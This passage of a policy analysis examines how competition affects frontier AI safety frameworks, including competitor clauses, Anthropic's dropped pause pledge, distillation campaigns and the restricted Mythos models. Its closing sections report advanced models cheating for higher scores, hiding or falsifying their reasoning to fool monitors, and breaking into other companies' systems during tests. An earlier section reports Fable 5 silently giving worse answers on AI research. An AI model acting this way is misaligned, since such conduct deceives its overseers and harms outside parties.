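| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic does not promise to delay |

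None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait when a careless rival is close behind. It may continue, but it must keep its existing protections and explain its reasoning.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains the same three situations and promises. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and described the change as mostly a clarification. The statement expresses an intention but creates no duty.

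Anthropic's redefinition of "highly capable" elsewhere in the policy may matter more, because both promises to delay apply only to models that meet that description. In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July definition required either that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automated research. Doubling is a high bar. In Anthropic's illustration, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the effective scale of training, a doubled year would bring roughly an 81-fold increase.

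Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. This definition is sensible, but it means a model could be doing a very large share of Anthropic's research without triggering either promise to delay.

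Anthropic has a stricter procedure for arguments from marginal risk. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish a comparison of its abilities and protections with theirs. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's clause requires no approval from outside its management, although its board can reverse a decision.

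Other companies make a similar comparison in other parts of their frameworks. Meta's framework of February 2025, which OpenAI credits with informing its criteria for severe risks, reserved its highest level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already on the market could fall below that level without a separate clause about rivals. In its framework of the same month, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) later introduced a third version of that framework, described as covering more areas of risk.

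### The company that benefits judges its rival

One objection is that the company judging a rival would benefit from finding it careless. OpenAI's advisory group relies on public evidence of other companies' safeguards when it estimates the baseline risk. A rival that keeps its safeguards secret, perhaps so that attackers cannot study them, could look more careless than it is.

Defenders can reply that OpenAI would have to announce the change and support its claim to be more careful. The rival would then have a strong reason to contest an unfair description, and its engineers would know the facts. This does constrain use of the clause, but OpenAI could instead appeal to baseline risk, less visibly and without naming a rival.

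Anthropic's procedure is better on paper because the trust is separate from management. However, the trust's approval is necessary only if the comparison with rivals played "a major role". The company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it, so they can decide that the comparison played only a minor part. Anthropic also publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, and the policy leaves it unclear whether the trust must approve before a launch.

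### Staying slightly above the least careful company

OpenAI's requirement that it remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Its success would depend on how well companies can measure each other's safeguards.

Three hypothetical companies, A, B and C, have safeguards that block 90%, 80% and 70% of dangerous requests, respectively. They take turns, starting with A. On its turn, each company compares itself with its least careful rival and, if that rival is less careful, lowers its own safeguards to one percentage point above the rival's level.

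| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| If each measures its rivals correctly | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| If each underrates its rivals by 5 points, after one round | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| If each underrates its rivals by 5 points, after two rounds | 54% | 50% | 46% |

If the measurements are correct, A and B lower their safeguards almost to C's level and then stop. C cannot use the rule because nobody is less careful than C. The decline starts again only if C weakens its safeguards for some other reason.

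If each company slightly underestimates its rivals' safeguards, nothing stops safeguards from falling. A believes that C blocks 65%, sets its own safeguards at 66%, and in fact becomes less careful than C. B then does the same to A, and C to B. Each company believes that it is still one point more careful than its least careful rival. By its own mistaken figures, each would also pass the test of not raising the overall risk, because it thinks people could already get the same help elsewhere.

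A company will tend to underrate its rivals' safeguards, even without meaning to, because it knows about all of its own and only some of theirs. OpenAI's promise to share information is therefore more important than its promise to keep stronger safeguards than its rivals, which means little if nobody can check it. Sharing would work best if companies agreed on common tests, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

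The rule is still better than no rule, because without it companies under pressure could lower their safeguards without limit. A requirement to stay above the weakest rival at least makes them look for evidence. Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better protections encourages stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund think it could support a race to the top and hope that other companies will copy it. But the promise covers only improvements that Anthropic can make at similar or lower cost, so it would do least to encourage the expensive protections that companies have most reason to avoid.

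### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

The reaction to version 3.0 was largely about trust. According to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some then complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look firmer than it was. Zarkesh later cited the change as an example of competition shaping Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic can withdraw its best-known promise when it becomes inconvenient, outsiders have less reason to rely on the promises that replaced it.

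Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, accepted that its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Williams and Freund report some disagreement about how strong the old commitment was. The footnote supports Anthropic's account that the commitment was always conditional. But Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment in the opening lines and put the exception in a footnote, so it is responsible for what most readers will believe.

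Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new text but became more favourable as they studied it. Their main defence of it compares three courses open to Anthropic. The first was to keep the promise and actually pause, in which case, by its own argument, it would have lost its influence over safety. The second was to keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its model added. The third was to drop the promise openly, explain why, and offer something in return. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

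This defence depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely, so they did not think much was lost, but they accept that the promise still did some good. It made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. Even a modest chance of a pause might therefore have been worth preserving. However, Anthropic has delayed part of the training of a new model since dropping the promise.

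Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. They worry that some will treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### What Anthropic offered in exchange

The main replacement is the Risk Report. A system card mostly describes one model, whereas a Risk Report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. If the company finds that one of these models poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in its Frontier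 Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In February, none of its models met that condition, though the company was running trials of the process. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for a review in other cases. The rules for outside reviews are fairly strong. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost complete report, and they can publish their disagreements.

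Anthropic's July revision added a requirement to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report. But the company no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show it to at least 200 employees, a change meant to protect its most sensitive information as the company grows. It may also divide a report among several reviewers, so no single outside reviewer needs to see all of it.

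These measures give the public more information than the old policy did, but they give no one outside the company a general power to stop a release. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They suggest promises it could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval for the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would put Anthropic far behind a competitor, so the collective action problem does not explain why it left them out.

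### Whether any company has used its clause

No company appears to have invoked a competitor clause. In February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it does not seem to have done so. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because its advisory group can take rivals' models into account in an ordinary decision without telling the public.

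A company may also find it easier to change its framework than to use the exception in it. From October 2024, Anthropic had a clause that would have let it lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. It rewrote the policy instead, before any such rival had appeared. Anthropic's board must approve a rewrite, in consultation with the trust, but it does not need evidence about any competitor. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed change and leadership decides whether to adopt it, also without having to confirm that a rival has done anything.

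## The view that a company can compete and still release safely

Competition can also give a company a reason to be more careful. If recruits or customers prefer companies that take precautions, a company that takes fewer can lose them to its rivals. Anthropic has built its strategy on this idea. OpenAI puts more weight on a separate argument, that releasing models in small steps helps make them safe. Any company also has to consider its reputation and legal liability.

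### How a safety practice spreads between rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how his "Race to the Top" theory works in hiring. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have a similar effect.

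The theory is plausible for some practices and much less so for others. Suppose 100 candidates a year have offers from two companies, and five choose the first because it allows outside evaluations. If the second company values each recruit at $4 million, it loses $20 million a year, so it should copy the practice if that costs less. But delaying one launch a year by a month would cost $2 billion, using the figure from the earlier invented example, so the company would have to be losing 500 recruits a year to justify copying that practice. Competition for recruits therefore encourages precautions that are cheap and visible to candidates, rather than a few extra weeks of testing, which is neither.

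Rivals may also misread what job candidates want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that people will praise a practice because they hope to fit in at Anthropic, leading other companies to overestimate its importance. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Staff who resign over safety put less pressure on any one company if they consider its main rival just as irresponsible, as Coxon does.

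Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real", and he offers his theory as a counterweight. He also admits a tension in Anthropic's position, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz bases his main objection on that admission. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate", so rivals who follow Anthropic copy a standard that is too low and also race harder towards superintelligence. In an invented example, copying Anthropic cuts the risk of disaster from each new model from 10% to 5%, but the faster race produces two models in the time that one would have taken. The chance of a disaster in that time is 9.75%, almost the same as before. Amodei concedes that the theory still works to some extent for a company in second place, and Mowshowitz takes this as a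 reason for Anthropic not to lead.

Mowshowitz's low opinion of the standard has some support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has reviewers grade the main developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight adequate for such powerful systems. But an inadequate standard can still be worth copying if copying it does not speed up the race. His objection is much stronger against Anthropic's place at the front of the race than against its advertising of good practices to rivals.

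### Which practices have spread

Safety frameworks did spread, and many of them follow Anthropic's. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its own framework helped inspire the commitments that 16 companies signed at an international summit. But governments convened that summit, so the companies had political as well as commercial reasons to sign.

A newer example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI followed quickly, which fits Amodei's theory. But the White House had also taken up the idea and recommended similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, so it is hard to tell how much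 the market contributed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that placing evaluators inside AI companies is worth much without government backing. Bank supervisors can do their work because the law requires banks to admit them. He expects that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which should help with this, but they don't solve the larger problem that a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily.

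The mechanism Amodei describes also spreads looser practices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up development, and the faster pace gives companies a reason to weaken them further.

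The index also gives a rough idea of where the field is heading. In the summer of 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Rankings can't show whether the field is improving, since one company can rise only if another falls. The grades are more informative, and xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the controls they need. Even allowing for that objection, whatever pressure Anthropic exerts does not seem to reach every competitor.

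### What customers pay for

Business customers clearly pay for the protection of their own data, and this can conflict with protecting everyone else. Many want zero data retention, which Zarkesh said Anthropic had kept offering because of competition. But Anthropic needs to monitor traffic to catch some kinds of misuse, such as an attacker using stolen credentials to work through someone else's account.

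In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic announced a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers. The data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic will combine this with safeguards that detect misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which were among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) reported that the two companies were competing over retention policies and that more customers were considering open models to control their data.

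Customers' demands led Anthropic to design a safeguard it might not otherwise have built. If it works, customers will not have to choose between privacy and monitoring. In the meantime, however, Anthropic has given up some of its ability to detect misuse to keep those customers.

The US government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for refusing to relax its limits on Claude's use. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a demand from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to lift its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Euronews (2026) reported. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. In September, a court left the Pentagon's ban in place, according to Digital Journal's *US court refuses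 to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026).

Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, the kind of reward Amodei's theory predicts. By April, Anthropic was worth $800 billion, as much as OpenAI, so the dispute did not ruin it. But no good public figure exists for how many users switched or stayed, and Anthropic may have grown simply because people liked its models. The dispute was also about how customers may use a model, which is far more visible to the public than testing before a launch.

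### Learning from each release

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that fear "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing increasingly capable models and learning from each one.

OpenAI now expects AI to develop through a series of steadily more useful systems, and it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, earlier models would teach developers little about it, and extreme caution would make sense.

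Real use exposes rare failures that testers are likely to miss. Suppose a model fails badly in one session out of every 10,000. Testers who run 2,000 sessions have only an 18% chance of seeing the failure. A limited release of 50,000 sessions is almost certain to reveal it and would produce about five failures, whereas an immediate public launch might produce 100 in the first million sessions. Accepting about five failures to find the problem is reasonable if each one deletes files, but not if each one helps somebody start an epidemic.

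OpenAI accepts part of this, writing that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even relative to their benefits. In those cases it may test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed but not the AI itself. The example also doesn't support publishing a model's weights early. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers as soon as a problem appears, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied, and those people can remove the safeguards with further training. OpenAI says that anyone who shares weights should first consider how a malicious user could modify the model.

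The other half of the argument is that society needs practice. Altman gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, which society would need to meet with defences that work against any pathogen. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can use new models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities. This is a good reason to give defenders access first, but a weaker reason to give everyone access at once, because attackers would get the models too.

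Altman writes that society and technology evolve together and that this "requires time", but a company that fears being overtaken by competitors has a reason to release models closer together. If a hospital needs a year to adapt its security to each new level of AI and a new level arrives every four months, the hospital falls further behind with every release, however small each step is. The case for iterative deployment therefore depends on long enough pauses between releases, which OpenAI does not promise. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, and he adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

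Some harms also occur before release. The models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were undergoing OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, with their safeguards reduced so that testers could measure their capabilities. A cautious launch schedule would not have prevented the break-in. Many problems that appear only in use will also appear when a company's own staff use the model, as OpenAI found with its long-running agents, so a company can learn a good deal without selling the model.

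The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Altman's principles also serve as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. Iterative deployment invites the same suspicion, because a company that earns money from frequent launches would like the argument for it whether or not it was sound. The argument could still be right, but OpenAI drew its lesson from GPT-2, which turned out to be too weak to do much harm. That experience provides little evidence about models that OpenAI now rates High or Critical.

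### What an unsafe release costs the company

Driverless cars provide an example. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary competing with Waymo. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

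General Motors also cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the crash does not account for the whole loss. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the crash, but losing its permits and the trust of regulators did far more damage.

This incentive is weaker for frontier models than for robotaxis, because it can be harder to tell whose model contributed to a harm. It was clear at once whose car had struck the pedestrian. Cruise left the dragging out of its early public accounts, but it became widely known about three weeks later, when California suspended the permits. If somebody used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which chatbot it was, or whether the person could have succeeded without it. The companies whose models are easiest to trace would then have the most to fear, even if other companies were more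 careless.

Legal liability has the same problem of proof. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, which may eventually show how much courts will make them pay. Amodei thinks companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. Courts often look at an industry's usual practice when deciding what care was reasonable, so if every developer shortens its tests under competitive pressure, a developer with short tests becomes easier to defend.

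Investors have not applied much pressure either. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and still raised more than $81 billion. Such a warning also gives a company some protection if shareholders later claim it misled them.

### Whether safety is mostly advertising

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. The organisers also say that Anthropic presented self-improving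 AI to investors as a core advantage and lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They include the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and both safety campaigners and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The group is unusually broad, but most of its members have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so their agreement is not much evidence about how carefully the company tests its models. The complaint about weakened pledges is well founded, since Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause. The claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced and defended the February revision in public.

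Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now. She calls its reputation a "veneer of safety".

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to show that it can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei has since delayed the training of Anthropic's next model. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition gives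 people choice and helps prevent any one company from gathering too much power. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes does not. His judgment fits the evidence better than either the company's account or the statement's.

The statement's organisers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, although they say its rivals are in the same race. This could have the bad effect of teaching other companies to promise less. But if nobody complained when a company broke a safety promise, companies would risk nothing by making one, and recruits and customers could not use it to judge them.

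One way to tell a real market reward for a safety practice from advertising is to see whether dropping the practice hurts the company. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, was worth $800 billion in April, and went public in November at $1.5 trillion, so investors do not seem to have minded much. But they may have cared more about its revenue, and the valuations don't measure the effect on recruiting. The share of candidates who accepted Anthropic's offers before and after the change would be a better test of Amodei's theory, if the company published it.

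It also matters whether outsiders can check a practice and whether a company would adopt it for the publicity alone. Any company can write that safety comes first, but fewer would let evaluators publish a damaging report during a launch, or record in advance which test result would make them delay a launch. The most convincing evidence for a race to the top would be a company that lengthened its testing after losing customers or recruits to a more careful rival, but no such case seems to be on record.

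## The view that keeping a model from rivals drives the decision

A safety framework sets conditions for releasing a model but does not require a company to release a model that meets them. A company can therefore hold a model back for purely commercial reasons without breaking its framework, and it can describe the decision as caution. For example, it may want to prevent competitors from learning from the model or using it to build their own.

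Fear of competitors can also make a company hurry to reach a new ability before a developer or government it trusts less. A company can hurry and still keep its best models from rivals by training and using them as fast as possible while selling only weaker ones. On this view, a company's position relative to its rivals explains what happens to a powerful model better than the model's test results do.

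### How a release helps competitors

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work and use the grades in training. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model can yield powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

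In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It made larger accusations later that year. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on Anthropic's June letter to US senators, and *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) summarised a September report of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

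| When Anthropic made the accusation | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million, from May to July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the spring and 1.6 million a day from May to July, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

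Most of these numbers come from the accusers themselves. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked a similar campaign to people at Moonshot. The US government does support the general claim. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

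A count of exchanges does not measure how much ability a copier gained. Mike Masnick of Techdirt doubts that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on sale only briefly. He expects distilled models to stay some way behind the originals. But copiers can start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

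Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers get around the ban, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. US export rules don't prevent this either, because using a model over the internet does not count as exporting it, a former export official told Fortune (2026). The surest way to keep a model from rivals is therefore not to sell it widely.

Suppose a release would earn a company $3 billion but let a rival catch up six months sooner. If each month of lead is worth $400 million, the shorter lead loses the company $2.4 billion, and it should still release the model. If each month is worth $600 million, the company loses $3.6 billion and should keep the model to itself. Neither calculation includes the danger to the public.

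Rivals can also benefit without copying anything, because their engineers can use a released model to write code and plan experiments. A model kept inside the company speeds up only that company's research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining this effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

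In another invented example, two companies start at the same point. One doubles its speed with an internal model, while the other works 1.5 times as fast as before with the best model it can buy. After six months, the first has done 12 months' work at the old pace and the second has done nine, so the first is three months ahead. If it had sold its best model to the other company, it would have no lead.

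Withholding a model costs the company sales, and a rival with a similar model may take its customers. Withholding therefore makes most sense for a company that is well ahead of its rivals and can pay for its research from older products or investors' money.

### Why the same fear makes companies hurry

Anthropic supports export controls to "help maintain America's lead in AI". It warns that foreign developers could pass copied abilities to authoritarian governments for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A company that believes this has an unselfish reason to hurry as well as a commercial one. The unselfish reason is much like the "saviour premium" in Tan's model.

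Distillation adds to the pressure by shortening leads. If a company is six months ahead of the rival it fears, a six-week delay for testing uses up a quarter of its lead. If distillation cuts the lead to three months, the same delay uses up half. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model when no competitor is close also lapses once the company no longer has a significant lead, so successful distillation would end that promise sooner.

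However, releasing a better model sooner also gives the copiers a better model to copy. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, slower American releases would slow the Chinese developers too. A company that believes this and still wants to stay ahead would do best to speed up its research and withhold the results. This strategy is also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

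### Why Anthropic restricted its Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

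Others suspected commercial motives. InfoQ (2026) quoted a commenter who thought the model might be extremely expensive to run. It also described an online debate about whether the announcement was marketing, in which people recalled OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Anthropic may also have wanted to protect the model from being copied. It told the senators in June that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's abilities, but it said this two months after restricting the model.

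Anthropic's June release of a successor, in two versions, provides better evidence. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, while anyone could buy Fable 5, the same model with filters that block some requests or pass them to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the filters and prices, which help in judging the four explanations.

| Explanation for the restriction | What would support it | What happened |
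|---|---|---|
| Danger from cyberattacks | Anthropic releases the model once it has safeguards, and keeps only the dangerous uses closed | Fable 5 came out about two months later, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| Protection from rivals | The limits cover copying and AI research | Fable 5 blocked requests related to distillation and gave worse answers on building advanced AI |
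| Scarce computing power | A wide release follows cheaper running costs or new capacity | The new models cost about half as much to use as Mythos Preview |
| Publicity | Independent tests find the model weaker than Anthropic implied | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Fable 5 first, four points ahead of Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 |

The safety explanation best fits the continued restriction on Mythos 5. Fable 5 needs about as much computing power to run, and rivals could try to copy it too, so neither computing demands nor the risk of copying explains why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but not Mythos 5. The additional help Mythos 5 users get is mainly with the dangerous subjects that Fable 5's filters block.

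The original restriction in April is harder to explain. Anthropic may have needed two months to build the filters, make the model cheaper to run, or both. Its deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity suggests capacity was short. The price cut is weaker evidence, since a company can lower a price without lowering its costs. A company can also use a warning for publicity even if the warning is true.

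Anthropic's treatment of AI research looks more like protection from rivals. When Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic had it give worse answers to requests about building highly capable AI, without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly changed the model so that it openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker one. Anthropic had been open about its filters for biology and cyberattacks, where evasion could be most dangerous, and secretive only about the one that hindered its competitors. This weakens the argument that the secrecy was for safety because it made the filter harder to evade, though there is also a safety argument for slowing AI research everywhere.

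The most useful evidence would come from cases where the motives conflict. If a company with plenty of computing power and no close rival withholds a dangerous model that would sell well, safety is the likely reason. The reason is probably commercial if the company withholds a model that its own tests find harmless. Before restricting a model, a company could announce what would end the restriction, such as a certain share of the known flaws being fixed. Outsiders could then see whether it lifted the restriction when that condition was met or waited until a rival caught up.

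### Staff who doubt that their best models can be released

In November 2026, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. One problem was that models trained by trial and error learn to cheat for a higher score. Another was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people and systems monitoring them.

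According to the sources, people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

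The account is fairly good evidence that some of the reluctance to release is sincere, though its sources were anonymous and readers cannot tell how many of them had worked with the models. Anthropic had gone public five days earlier, and talk of secret models far ahead of the competition could please investors. But people trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to complain that their executives put profit before safety.

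A decision to keep a model internal may not be driven by safety, since a researcher worried about the model's dangers and an executive who wants to protect the company's lead could both favour it. They would disagree about using the model inside the company, because the researcher's concerns also apply there, while the executive's plan depends on using it there as much as possible. How the company uses a withheld model is therefore better evidence of its motives than the decision to withhold it.

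### The danger from a model that stays inside

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised frameworks and outside tests for concentrating on the check before a public release. Such a check works for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model can do harm before its release if a thief steals its weights, an employee misuses it, or it attacks other computers while its developer is testing it.

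Unreleased models have since attacked other companies' computers. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face reported the attack days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the same models also breached a second company and that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during tests.

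Testers turn off a model's refusals so they can measure what it can do, but they have much less reason to turn off monitoring, which can alert staff without affecting the result. Anthropic ran its models without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that published tests might not reflect how the companies use those models.

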